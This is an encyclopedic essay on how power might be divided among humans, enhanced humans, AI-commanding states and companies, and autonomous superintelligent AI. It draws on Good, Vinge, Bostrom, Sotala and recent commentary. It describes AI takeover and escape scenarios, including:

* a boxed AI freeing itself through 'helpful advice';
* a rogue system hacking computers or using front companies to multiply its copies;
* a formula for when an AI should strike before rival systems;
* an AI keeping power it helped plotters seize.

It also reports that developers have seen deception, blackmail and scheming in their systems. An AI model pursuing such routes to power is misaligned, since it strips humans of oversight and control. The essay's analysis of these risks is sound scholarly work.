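# Competition between humans and superintelligent agents, and how power would be divided among them

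## Superintelligent agents, their human rivals and the kinds of power they could hold

Some research on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who would hold power if humans competed with superintelligent agents. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever it is made of. None exists yet, so the arguments rest mostly on theory, formal models and analogies with earlier rivalries.

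Four kinds of agent could compete for power: people as they are now, people who have enhanced their minds or moved them into computers, human groups that command AI, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world where they coexist. Around 2050, fully automated companies do nearly all productive work. The intelligences that run them surpass any human but cannot vote. Human voters tax the companies, write law directly into their software and live on the proceeds as if retired. Anyone who wants to become much more than a biological human must first give up legal standing as one, including the vote, the income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive enough money for a homestead in space. There, former humans and abandoned company divisions redesign themselves without limit. They trade, merge and occasionally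 fight, and one that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

The voters in this scenario have legal power but very little other power. Moravec expected the companies to study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", and it is not obvious why voters would be harder to steer than customers.

### Superintelligence, agents and goals

An early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), requires a superintelligence to excel in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom's definition does not depend on what the superintelligence is made of, and he allowed for networked computers and even cultured brain tissue. *What is "superintelligence"?*, from AISafety.info, adds that a human with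 enough technological augmentation would qualify, so superintelligent agents could include people as well as machines.

Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. It would be harder to exclude a company staffed by thousands of copies of one AI system. The statistician I. J. Good had already written in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

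Superintelligence could also come in different grades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds of a better design. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

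An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about particular outcomes, which are its goals. Having goals need not involve feeling. Good noted, for example, that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. A superintelligent agent makes its own plans to reach its goals. Vinge thought that building a superintelligence that only gives advice would not prevent it from competing with humans. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would devise "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. This argument concerns the prisoner's ability to escape and assumes that he wants to.

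Whether an AI system would want such power is a question of alignment, meaning whether its goals agree with those its makers or humanity intended. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives the standard reason for worry, which is that human preferences are complex and poorly understood, and probably only a narrow subset of possible goals would lead to results people would welcome. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is less pessimistic. Amodei rejects the view that training inevitably produces power-seeking machines, arguing that models take on a range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still treats misalignment as a real risk because developers have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming in their systems.

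A second difficulty with the phrase "its makers or humanity" is that a system can do exactly what its makers want while they use it against everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Successful alignment would make AI systems obedient without determining whom they obey.

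### Self-improvement and takeoff

In recursive self-improvement, a mind improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. In Sotala's example, an AI system improves its pattern recognition, which helps it find inefficiencies in its own workings. Removing them frees processing time that it can use to find more. Humans have done something similar through technology and social organisation, but the core of the brain has not changed. Better software alone can produce large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. This is only one benchmark, and many problems do not allow such large improvements.

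AI still depends on people to build its successors. Amodei reported that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next generation of models, and he thought it might be only one or two years before a generation of AI built its successor autonomously.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. It may be fast, taking days to months, or slow, taking years. Writers draw the line in different places, and Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, defines a fast takeoff as one lasting hours to weeks and calls one lasting months slow. Pimpale expects current methods to lead to a slow takeoff. Early theorists often imagined a hand-written program that could revise itself immediately, whereas a large language model needs a long training run for each new version.

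### The idea from Good to Bostrom

Good's 1962 essay includes most of the contestants. He expected that people would educate a sufficiently clever machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would advance explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted a single such machine, under United Nations control, because several "would come into conflict". But he also thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would probably decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. If machine intelligence had a limit, he placed his hopes in specially bred men and women.

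Three years later, Good (1965) reduced the argument to two steps in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

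Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that competition among humans makes every advance in automation so valuable, economically and militarily, that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Moravec, writing in the same year, had more faith in law, at least on Earth, and expected diverse entities to compete beyond the planet.

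Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its present vocabulary, including "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book much clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

As of December 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence, meaning one that exceeds the best humans by a wide margin in nearly all cognitive tasks. AI surpasses people at some of these tasks and not at others. In January Amodei wrote that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Results in software are more uneven. Models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer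 a day or more. But in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its new model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to software on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. This was the best result in the comparison.

### What each contestant brings

Unmodified humans think at one speed and cannot copy themselves. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala used, and the child may not do productive work for two or three decades. But humans have bodies, the law recognises them as persons, and they own the companies and the land and command the existing armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Moravec pointed out that owners can keep collecting profits after machines have replaced every worker, and he saw neither precedent nor motive for giving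 robots the vote. These advantages last only as long as somebody enforces them. In Moravec's scheme, humans discipline a disobedient company partly with force they buy from other companies, so their control over machines depends on other machines.

Enhanced humans gain new abilities while keeping their bodies and legal standing. Vinge thought joining people to computers might be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He was not convinced that this would be safer. One of his reviewers warned of "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a newly designed mind might be gentler than one descended from predators.

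An upload is a person run as software from a detailed scan of their brain. No one has made one. An upload could in principle run faster than a living brain and copy itself, and Sotala noted that the law might treat it as the same person as before. If so, it would have that person's property as well as these advantages. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds more generally and expect that mass production could give them superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence.

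The human groups that command AI are mainly states and large companies. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the American government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These groups also compete with each other. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, even as the American military was using its model Claude in operations in Iran. As long as its AI obeys, a government looks like the best-equipped competitor, since it has an army, a treasury and legal authority as well as the AI's abilities.

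Unlike most of its human rivals, an AI system that acts for itself would start with no property in its own name, no vote and no body. Its strengths would be its speed and the number of copies that can run at once. Amodei describes a future system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a similar list published by Edge, Bostrom stressed that each new copy starts with everything its predecessors knew, unlike a human child.

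Even a small difference in speed adds up: by Sotala's reckoning a mind that is 10 percent faster gains more than a month in a year. But adding processors does not always add speed. Amdahl's law, a rule of computer engineering, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a task splits among *n* processors and the rest must run in sequence, the whole task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

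With *f* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,000, the factor is about 20, and adding more processors cannot raise it above 20. More processors may still let a mind take on larger problems in the same time. Laboratory experiments and factories also impose delays, as Amodei concedes.

Lacking a body and legal standing may handicap an AI system less than it seems. The system can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and people already get a lot done through others they have never met. Sotala suggested that a system might earn money through a front company, or take over other people's computers. He estimated that it could run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming that it hacked no better than the best malware writers of 2012, that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that one mind needed 10¹³ operations per second. The estimate depends heavily on the last assumption,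 and no one knows how much computation a mind requires.

### What power is

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) quotes this definition and cautions that Weber's word, *Macht*, is narrower and more coercive than the English "power". This section uses a slightly wider definition, in which power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including when others resist. It covers both "power to" do something and "power over" somebody. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) treats "power over" as a kind of "power to".

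People's power to get what they want and their power over others can move in opposite directions. Moravec's pensioners can have almost anything they ask for, so they can satisfy their wants far better than people today, but their power over the companies that supply them may be declining. Lukes, following the philosopher Peter Morriss, also separates being powerless from being in someone else's power. Humans could lose their influence over events without any AI system setting out to rule them. However, Lukes argues that those who could remedy the weakness of others and do not are responsible for it and count as powerful.

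Power takes several forms. Military power is the ability to destroy, or to compel by threatening destruction, and it now includes the ability to attack computer networks. Economic power comes from controlling what others need. Segal observes that a technology company could cut off a weak state's access to data, computing or models in a dispute. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind others, through votes, offices and laws. Persuasive power is the ability to change what others believe or want, and it depends least on having a body or money. Those who hold one form can use it to gain another, so a competitor that is weak in one form is not necessarily weak overall.

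Capability, resources and will are also easy to confuse. Capability here means what an agent can do by its own skill. Sotala distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as on thinking. A brilliant system on a disconnected computer has plenty of intelligence but little optimization power. Having resources is also different from having power. Lukes calls equating the two the "vehicle fallacy", citing Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had military superiority but could not get what it wanted. Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way. For AI, the practical difficulty is that counts of chips and missiles are available, but there are few good measures of what their owners could achieve with them.

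Having a weapon is different from being willing to use it. For a time in the late 1940s and early 1950s, the United States had a usable nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union did not. Several senior American officers favoured a preventive war, but it never happened. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", and concludes that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as a decisive advantage. For Lukes, power is a capacity that its holder may choose not to exercise, and equating power with its use is the "exercise fallacy". Pimpale's approach is the better guide to what a given government would do next year. Over longer periods it seems safer to consider capacity and willingness separately, because an election, a coup or a new round of training can change whether a holder is willing to use a weapon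 it still has.

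## Decisive strategic advantage, single rule and divided power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between having a decisive strategic advantage and using it. His standard of complete world domination does not specify how much the winner could lose or how long its domination would have to last. Whether an actor meets that standard also depends on its opponents. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require safety from future attacks, which is much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction.

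### How large an advantage has to be

Racing advocates want the United States to develop powerful AI before China does. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks they usually have a very demanding goal, which is for America to be able to impose its values on other countries at an "acceptable moral cost" and make them last. No state has ever had that much power. Mateusz adds two examples to the American failures in Vietnam and Iraq: Afghanistan and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. The island's inhabitants number at most a few hundred and have stone-age technology, yet they have violently repelled every attempt at contact. Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have little to gain there. A modern army could presumably take the island in a day, so the example mostly concerns what a country would have to do or give up for control.

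Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too vague for judging particular weapons and proposes a narrower test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. It need not conquer anyone at first. Pimpale reasons that in a slow takeoff, an actor that keeps improving while its rivals stand still will eventually dominate them. That seems right as long as the actor can keep holding its rivals back. But they would still have their existing nuclear weapons, so the actor also needs a way to prevent or withstand retaliation. It could stop enemy leaders from ordering a second strike, destroy their weapons before launch, or use shelters and missile defences to make the strike bearable.

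A decisive strategic advantage depends partly on the owner's willingness to use a weapon, so the same weapon can be decisive for one owner and useless to another. Pimpale gives the example of a disease engineered to kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might release but a democracy would not.

An AI system could do enormous harm without meeting either standard. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI system could have such an advantage without being a superintelligence, if it were good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. Some humans already have one, since whoever controls a large nuclear arsenal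 could start a world war.

Sotala also explains why an AI system might attack before it could expect to win. If several systems are preparing to take over, each one that waits risks letting another move first. Suppose a system would succeed with probability *p* if it acted now and *p*′ if it prepared for another year, and that a rival will move first during that year with probability *r*. If being second is worth nothing, waiting is better only when

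(1 − *r*) *p*′ > *p*.

With *p* = 0.10, *p*′ = 0.40 and *r* = 0.80, waiting gives the system a 0.08 chance of taking over, so it does better by acting now, with a 0.10 chance. The calculation assumes that the system cares only about taking over and loses nothing extra by failing. A system that expected tolerable treatment from its makers would have a reason not to attempt a takeover at all. Sotala adds that some systems might attack only to gain autonomy or to protect themselves from stronger ones.

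### One decision-maker at the top

The holder of a decisive advantage could use it to create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

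Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. If all advanced cultures came to share the same values, he would count them together as a singleton. He would also count a moral code whose followers favour one another, if it spread to everyone and coordinated their behaviour well enough. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. This makes the concept useful for asking whether a civilisation could avoid destroying itself, but of little use for working out who has power within it. A singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals. A superintelligent one might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed, or it might control everything they did. Bostrom does not say how much control is enough to be "effective".

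He thinks a singleton could be good or bad. A bad one would be worse than a bad state because nothing outside it could correct it. Today, rivals may overtake or invade a badly run country, and its people may emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought the country may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike on the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. It could also have used the arsenal to bargain for a strong international government with a nuclear monopoly.

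The American atomic arsenal was small at first. About a month after Hiroshima, American air planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the United States had an estimated 13 in 1947 and about 50 towards the end of 1948, with 60 bombers modified to carry them. Crews would probably have had to aim by radar, at night, from above 25,000 feet, and could not be sure of hitting within a mile or two of the target. But the arsenal was improving quickly. In May 1948, after a successful series of tests, officials told President Truman to expect more bombs, and more powerful ones. He replied, according to CrimeReads, "Why, that's enough to wipe out a good part of the world."

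It is uncertain whether this would have been enough to dominate the world. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have done it by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it but might have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. American commanders do not seem to have thought the answer obvious either. As late as May 1949, a committee of six officers submitted a report on what the planned air offensive would achieve, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949).

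In 1948 the United States may not have had even a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense, because about 50 bombs, dropped so inaccurately, probably could not have killed ten million people. It is even less likely to have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It might have had the ability that Pimpale's test requires, because repeatedly destroying Soviet nuclear plants would have been enough, if its bombers could find them.

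In a 1946 paper published by the US State Department, American officials wrote that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time" and urged international control before other nations had the bomb. Under the Baruch plan of that year, the United States would have given up its monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily have outvoted it.

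Some people wanted to apply more pressure. The mathematician John von Neumann supported preventive war, while the philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that a threat of war would be enough to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy or a world government (Perkins 1994). The US government never made such a threat effective, and its nuclear monopoly did not prevent serious challenges. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to West Berlin. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes this as the peak of sixteen months of tension.

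Under Pimpale's test, America's lack of will to use its nuclear advantage is enough to show that the advantage was not decisive. But Soviet leaders could not be sure of American intentions, and they built their own bomb. An advantage that its owner would never use can still frighten rivals into arming or attacking first.

Willingness to use a decisive advantage also depends on how much harm it would cause. Bostrom asks what a country would do if it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their arms. Much of the case against using the nuclear monopoly would then disappear. An AI system might also lack other motives that restrain people. Most humans would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and many refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit.

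### Rule by treaty

A group of states could also gain a decisive strategic advantage by consent. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that creates a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, with strong punishments for countries that defect. The collective leadership of the countries in charge would then hold the advantage. No country would need to use force to gain it, although the members would probably need force in reserve.

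A body that controlled only AI research is hard to classify under these definitions. It would pass Pimpale's test if its leaders could stop all competing development, but it might not be a singleton, because it would have no say over taxes or borders. If its members could withdraw or refuse to enforce its decisions, it would lack the unilateral ability that Pimpale requires, because it would depend on a new agreement each time it acted.

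An independent force would solve that problem, but states are reluctant to create one. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) describes a 1945 proposal by the American politician Harold Stassen for a United Nations air force armed with nuclear weapons. Truman's administration rejected it, partly because it threatened the American monopoly. If the strongest member supplies the force instead, the treaty body has an advantage only while that member cooperates.

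### Who would hold the advantage

Control of the first atomic bombs was divided within the United States. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, mostly as construction workers and building operators. The scientists answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government ultimately to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. Grace remarked in the reading group that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to. AI could make this easier for a small group, so it matters whether a decisive strategic advantage is held by a state, a company, a faction inside one of them or the AI itself.

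States can use an advantage openly most easily, since they can reveal a powerful weapon and rely on the threat alone. Pimpale contrasts this with covert capabilities, such as an AI company's secret drone swarm, which lose their value once the government discovers them. A company with such a weapon would have to use it to benefit from it, and Pimpale expects more harm as a result.

A company with a large lead in AI might lose it to its government. In the reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He made an exception for very fast changes in capability, especially if they surprised most of the world.

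A small group has traditionally needed many helpers to seize a country, and each can refuse or switch sides. Bostrom points out that the plotters can also turn on each other. If 60 people out of 100 take power from the rest, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 can exclude the other 15. Anyone invited to join therefore has reason to fear being excluded later. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for helpers by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The risk of a coup would be greatest if AI systems were loyal to a few leaders instead of to the law, if someone had secretly built in such a loyalty, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems.

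The plotters would then depend on their AI. If it had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had helped them take. An AI might also gain power without a coup. Sotala imagines a system that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by disagreeing with it. The company's directors would hold the advantage on paper, but in practice it would belong to whichever side got its way when the directors and the AI wanted different things.

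### From several powers to one

Unipolar and multipolar outcomes are the ends of a scale. Mateusz describes two cases that fall between them. In one, America could win a war against China and its partners but would suffer sizeable losses. In the other, America has the strongest position in negotiations but still has to compromise. A rough way to place an outcome on the scale is to count the actors that can block an important decision. The number may vary by subject. For example, a single state might control the best AI while several others keep nuclear weapons that could deter it.

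Lead time affects where on this scale a takeoff ends, but a world that starts with several superintelligent powers may not stay that way. Bostrom considers two projects that complete their takeoffs a few days apart, neither able to defeat the other. Another breakthrough follows later, perhaps in AI or nanotechnology. If research now runs a thousand times faster than human research, a three-day lead equals about eight years of research at the old speed, and could be enough for one project to conquer the other. Spying and leaks would cancel this effect if they had sped up as much as research. Digital minds might also fear retaliation less than people do, since they could restore themselves from backups.

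The powers could also unite by agreement. A treaty would spare them wars and arms races, but each would worry that the others were cheating, especially if forbidden research could be done on computers and leave few physical traces. To address this, they could create an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any member. That agency would in effect be a singleton, formed without conquest.

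Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organisations. Political units also break up, which weakens this evidence. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved.

A better argument relies on Bostrom's suggestion that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanent. If a divided world unites with probability *h* in each decade and never divides again, the probability that it is still divided after *n* decades is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* = 0.01, that is about 37 percent after a thousand years, and it continues to fall towards zero. The argument fails if *h* shrinks too quickly. Better encryption could reduce *h* by making central control harder, and so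 could weapons that favour defence. Settling space might end the process altogether, because regions too far apart to affect one another could each have a singleton.

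## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage has to get it from somewhere, and in most accounts of superintelligence it comes from thinking better than everyone else. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. A more intelligent actor develops better technology, makes better plans and persuades people more effectively.
2. Technology, planning and persuasion give it control of resources, including money, machines and other people's work.
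3. Control of resources compounds, because the actor can spend them on becoming more capable and acquiring more.
4. Nothing its rivals have makes up for the gap.

If all four premises are true, the most capable actor ends up with the most power, whether or not it was the first to appear. Weak versions of the premises are hard to deny, but they imply only that intelligence helps. The conclusion that one superintelligent actor could defeat all its rivals combined requires much stronger versions.

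### What a better mind could do

The case for the first premise is that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to the maximum. In 2026 machines began to exceed people at parts of research mathematics. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had supported many results in computer science (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

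Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. The work consists almost entirely of thinking, and a computer can often check the answer. An actor seeking power also has to anticipate what people, markets and armies will do, and more intelligence may help less with that. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their case for such limits on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε and doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays within a tolerance Δ for about

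*T* = *d* × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it by about 20 days, and a million times more precise by about 40. Quantum effects eventually make further precision impossible. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long.

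One reader replied that intelligence is mainly for steering events, which requires less foresight than predicting them. An expert pinball player cannot predict the ball's path far ahead but keeps the ball within reach of the flippers. Another reader pointed out that steering needs constant contact and quick corrections, and that an opponent can also make corrections or act at random. Chaos therefore looks like a serious obstacle for a system that must plan everything in advance, but a much smaller one for a system with sensors, money and time to adjust.

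Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

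Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting half of this prediction. The forecasting site Metaculus scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the humans are ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last result is a statistical tie, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

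Not everyone accepts that AI now forecasts as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI has probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on that benchmark. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also objects that short-term questions limit what such contests can show. De Neufville (2026) had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he says he now thinks they are close.

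Narayanan and Kapoor should expect a tie if humans and bots have both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. But the two would also tie for a season or two if the bots were in the process of overtaking humans. Even if accuracy is limited, the machines would keep their advantage in cost and speed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Hiring a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An actor that can check thousands of plans in a day has an advantage over one that can check ten, even if each check is no more accurate.

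Conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would affect the stock market, may matter more for power than ordinary forecasts, such as whether the party will win. Anyone choosing between plans has to make conditional forecasts, so good scores on ordinary ones are incomplete evidence of strategic ability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

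There is less evidence on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual experiments ask people to change an opinion, or at most to donate a £20 bonus to charity, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI could talk people into something dangerous. But an AI system may not need to persuade people to act against their own interests, because it could pay them or offer them help against an enemy they already have.

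### From ability to resources

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the second premise. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that people owe theirs more to technology than to their brains, which have changed little since prehistoric times. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they expect people to prevent that capability from turning into dangerous power through measures such as monitoring, audits and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

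That last claim is least convincing for tasks where the human contributes little. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they reply that few real tasks require superhuman speed. This may be true of most jobs, but speed matters more when an opponent is trying to act first. They also exclude military AI, so their analysis leaves out a large part of the question of who would hold power.

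Their argument about bottlenecks is stronger. The program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Drug trials and economic policies also take time to test. If experiments that can't be sped up take a fifth of a research project's time, Amdahl's law implies that even instant thinking would make the project only five times faster.

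Manufacturing adds further delays. Bauschard (2026) observes in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score does not produce a fleet of drones. Someone still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, supply the energy and move the drones to the war. Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* uses the term "implementation capacity" for the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale, and treats it as something that intelligence can be used to gain. Gaining it may take years, though. Electric power hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it.

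The economic evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

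These figures count against the idea that cognitive ability turns quickly into economic power. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligent agent acting for itself, because they measure what human organisations do with AI they are still learning to use. An agent running its own company would not have to retrain its staff, and one willing to break the law would not wait for regulatory approval. Either would still need electricity and factories. Even so, doing research five times faster would be a very large advantage over an otherwise equal rival.

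A different objection is that clever people are not usually in charge. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, it does not reliably bring power, since physicists do not run the world. In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

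This is a good reason not to infer power from test scores, but it may not protect humans. If groups benefit more from intelligence than individuals do, a system that can run as thousands of cooperating copies should benefit as a group does. One reader made this point in reply to Patel and added that such a system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's. The copies would still lack legal authority, but officials or company directors who wanted their help could act for them.

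### Compounding gains and the assets of rivals

The third premise is plausible because money can buy chips, which can run more copies of an AI, which can earn more money. Such growth can be very fast at first. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another seven months at the same rate would produce about $114 billion, far more than he could hope to win from the other traders. This example doesn't show whether a whole economy could keep compounding for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated goods and services to become cheap, which would pass much of the benefit to customers. Compounding also widens a leader's proportional lead only if the leader grows faster than its rivals.

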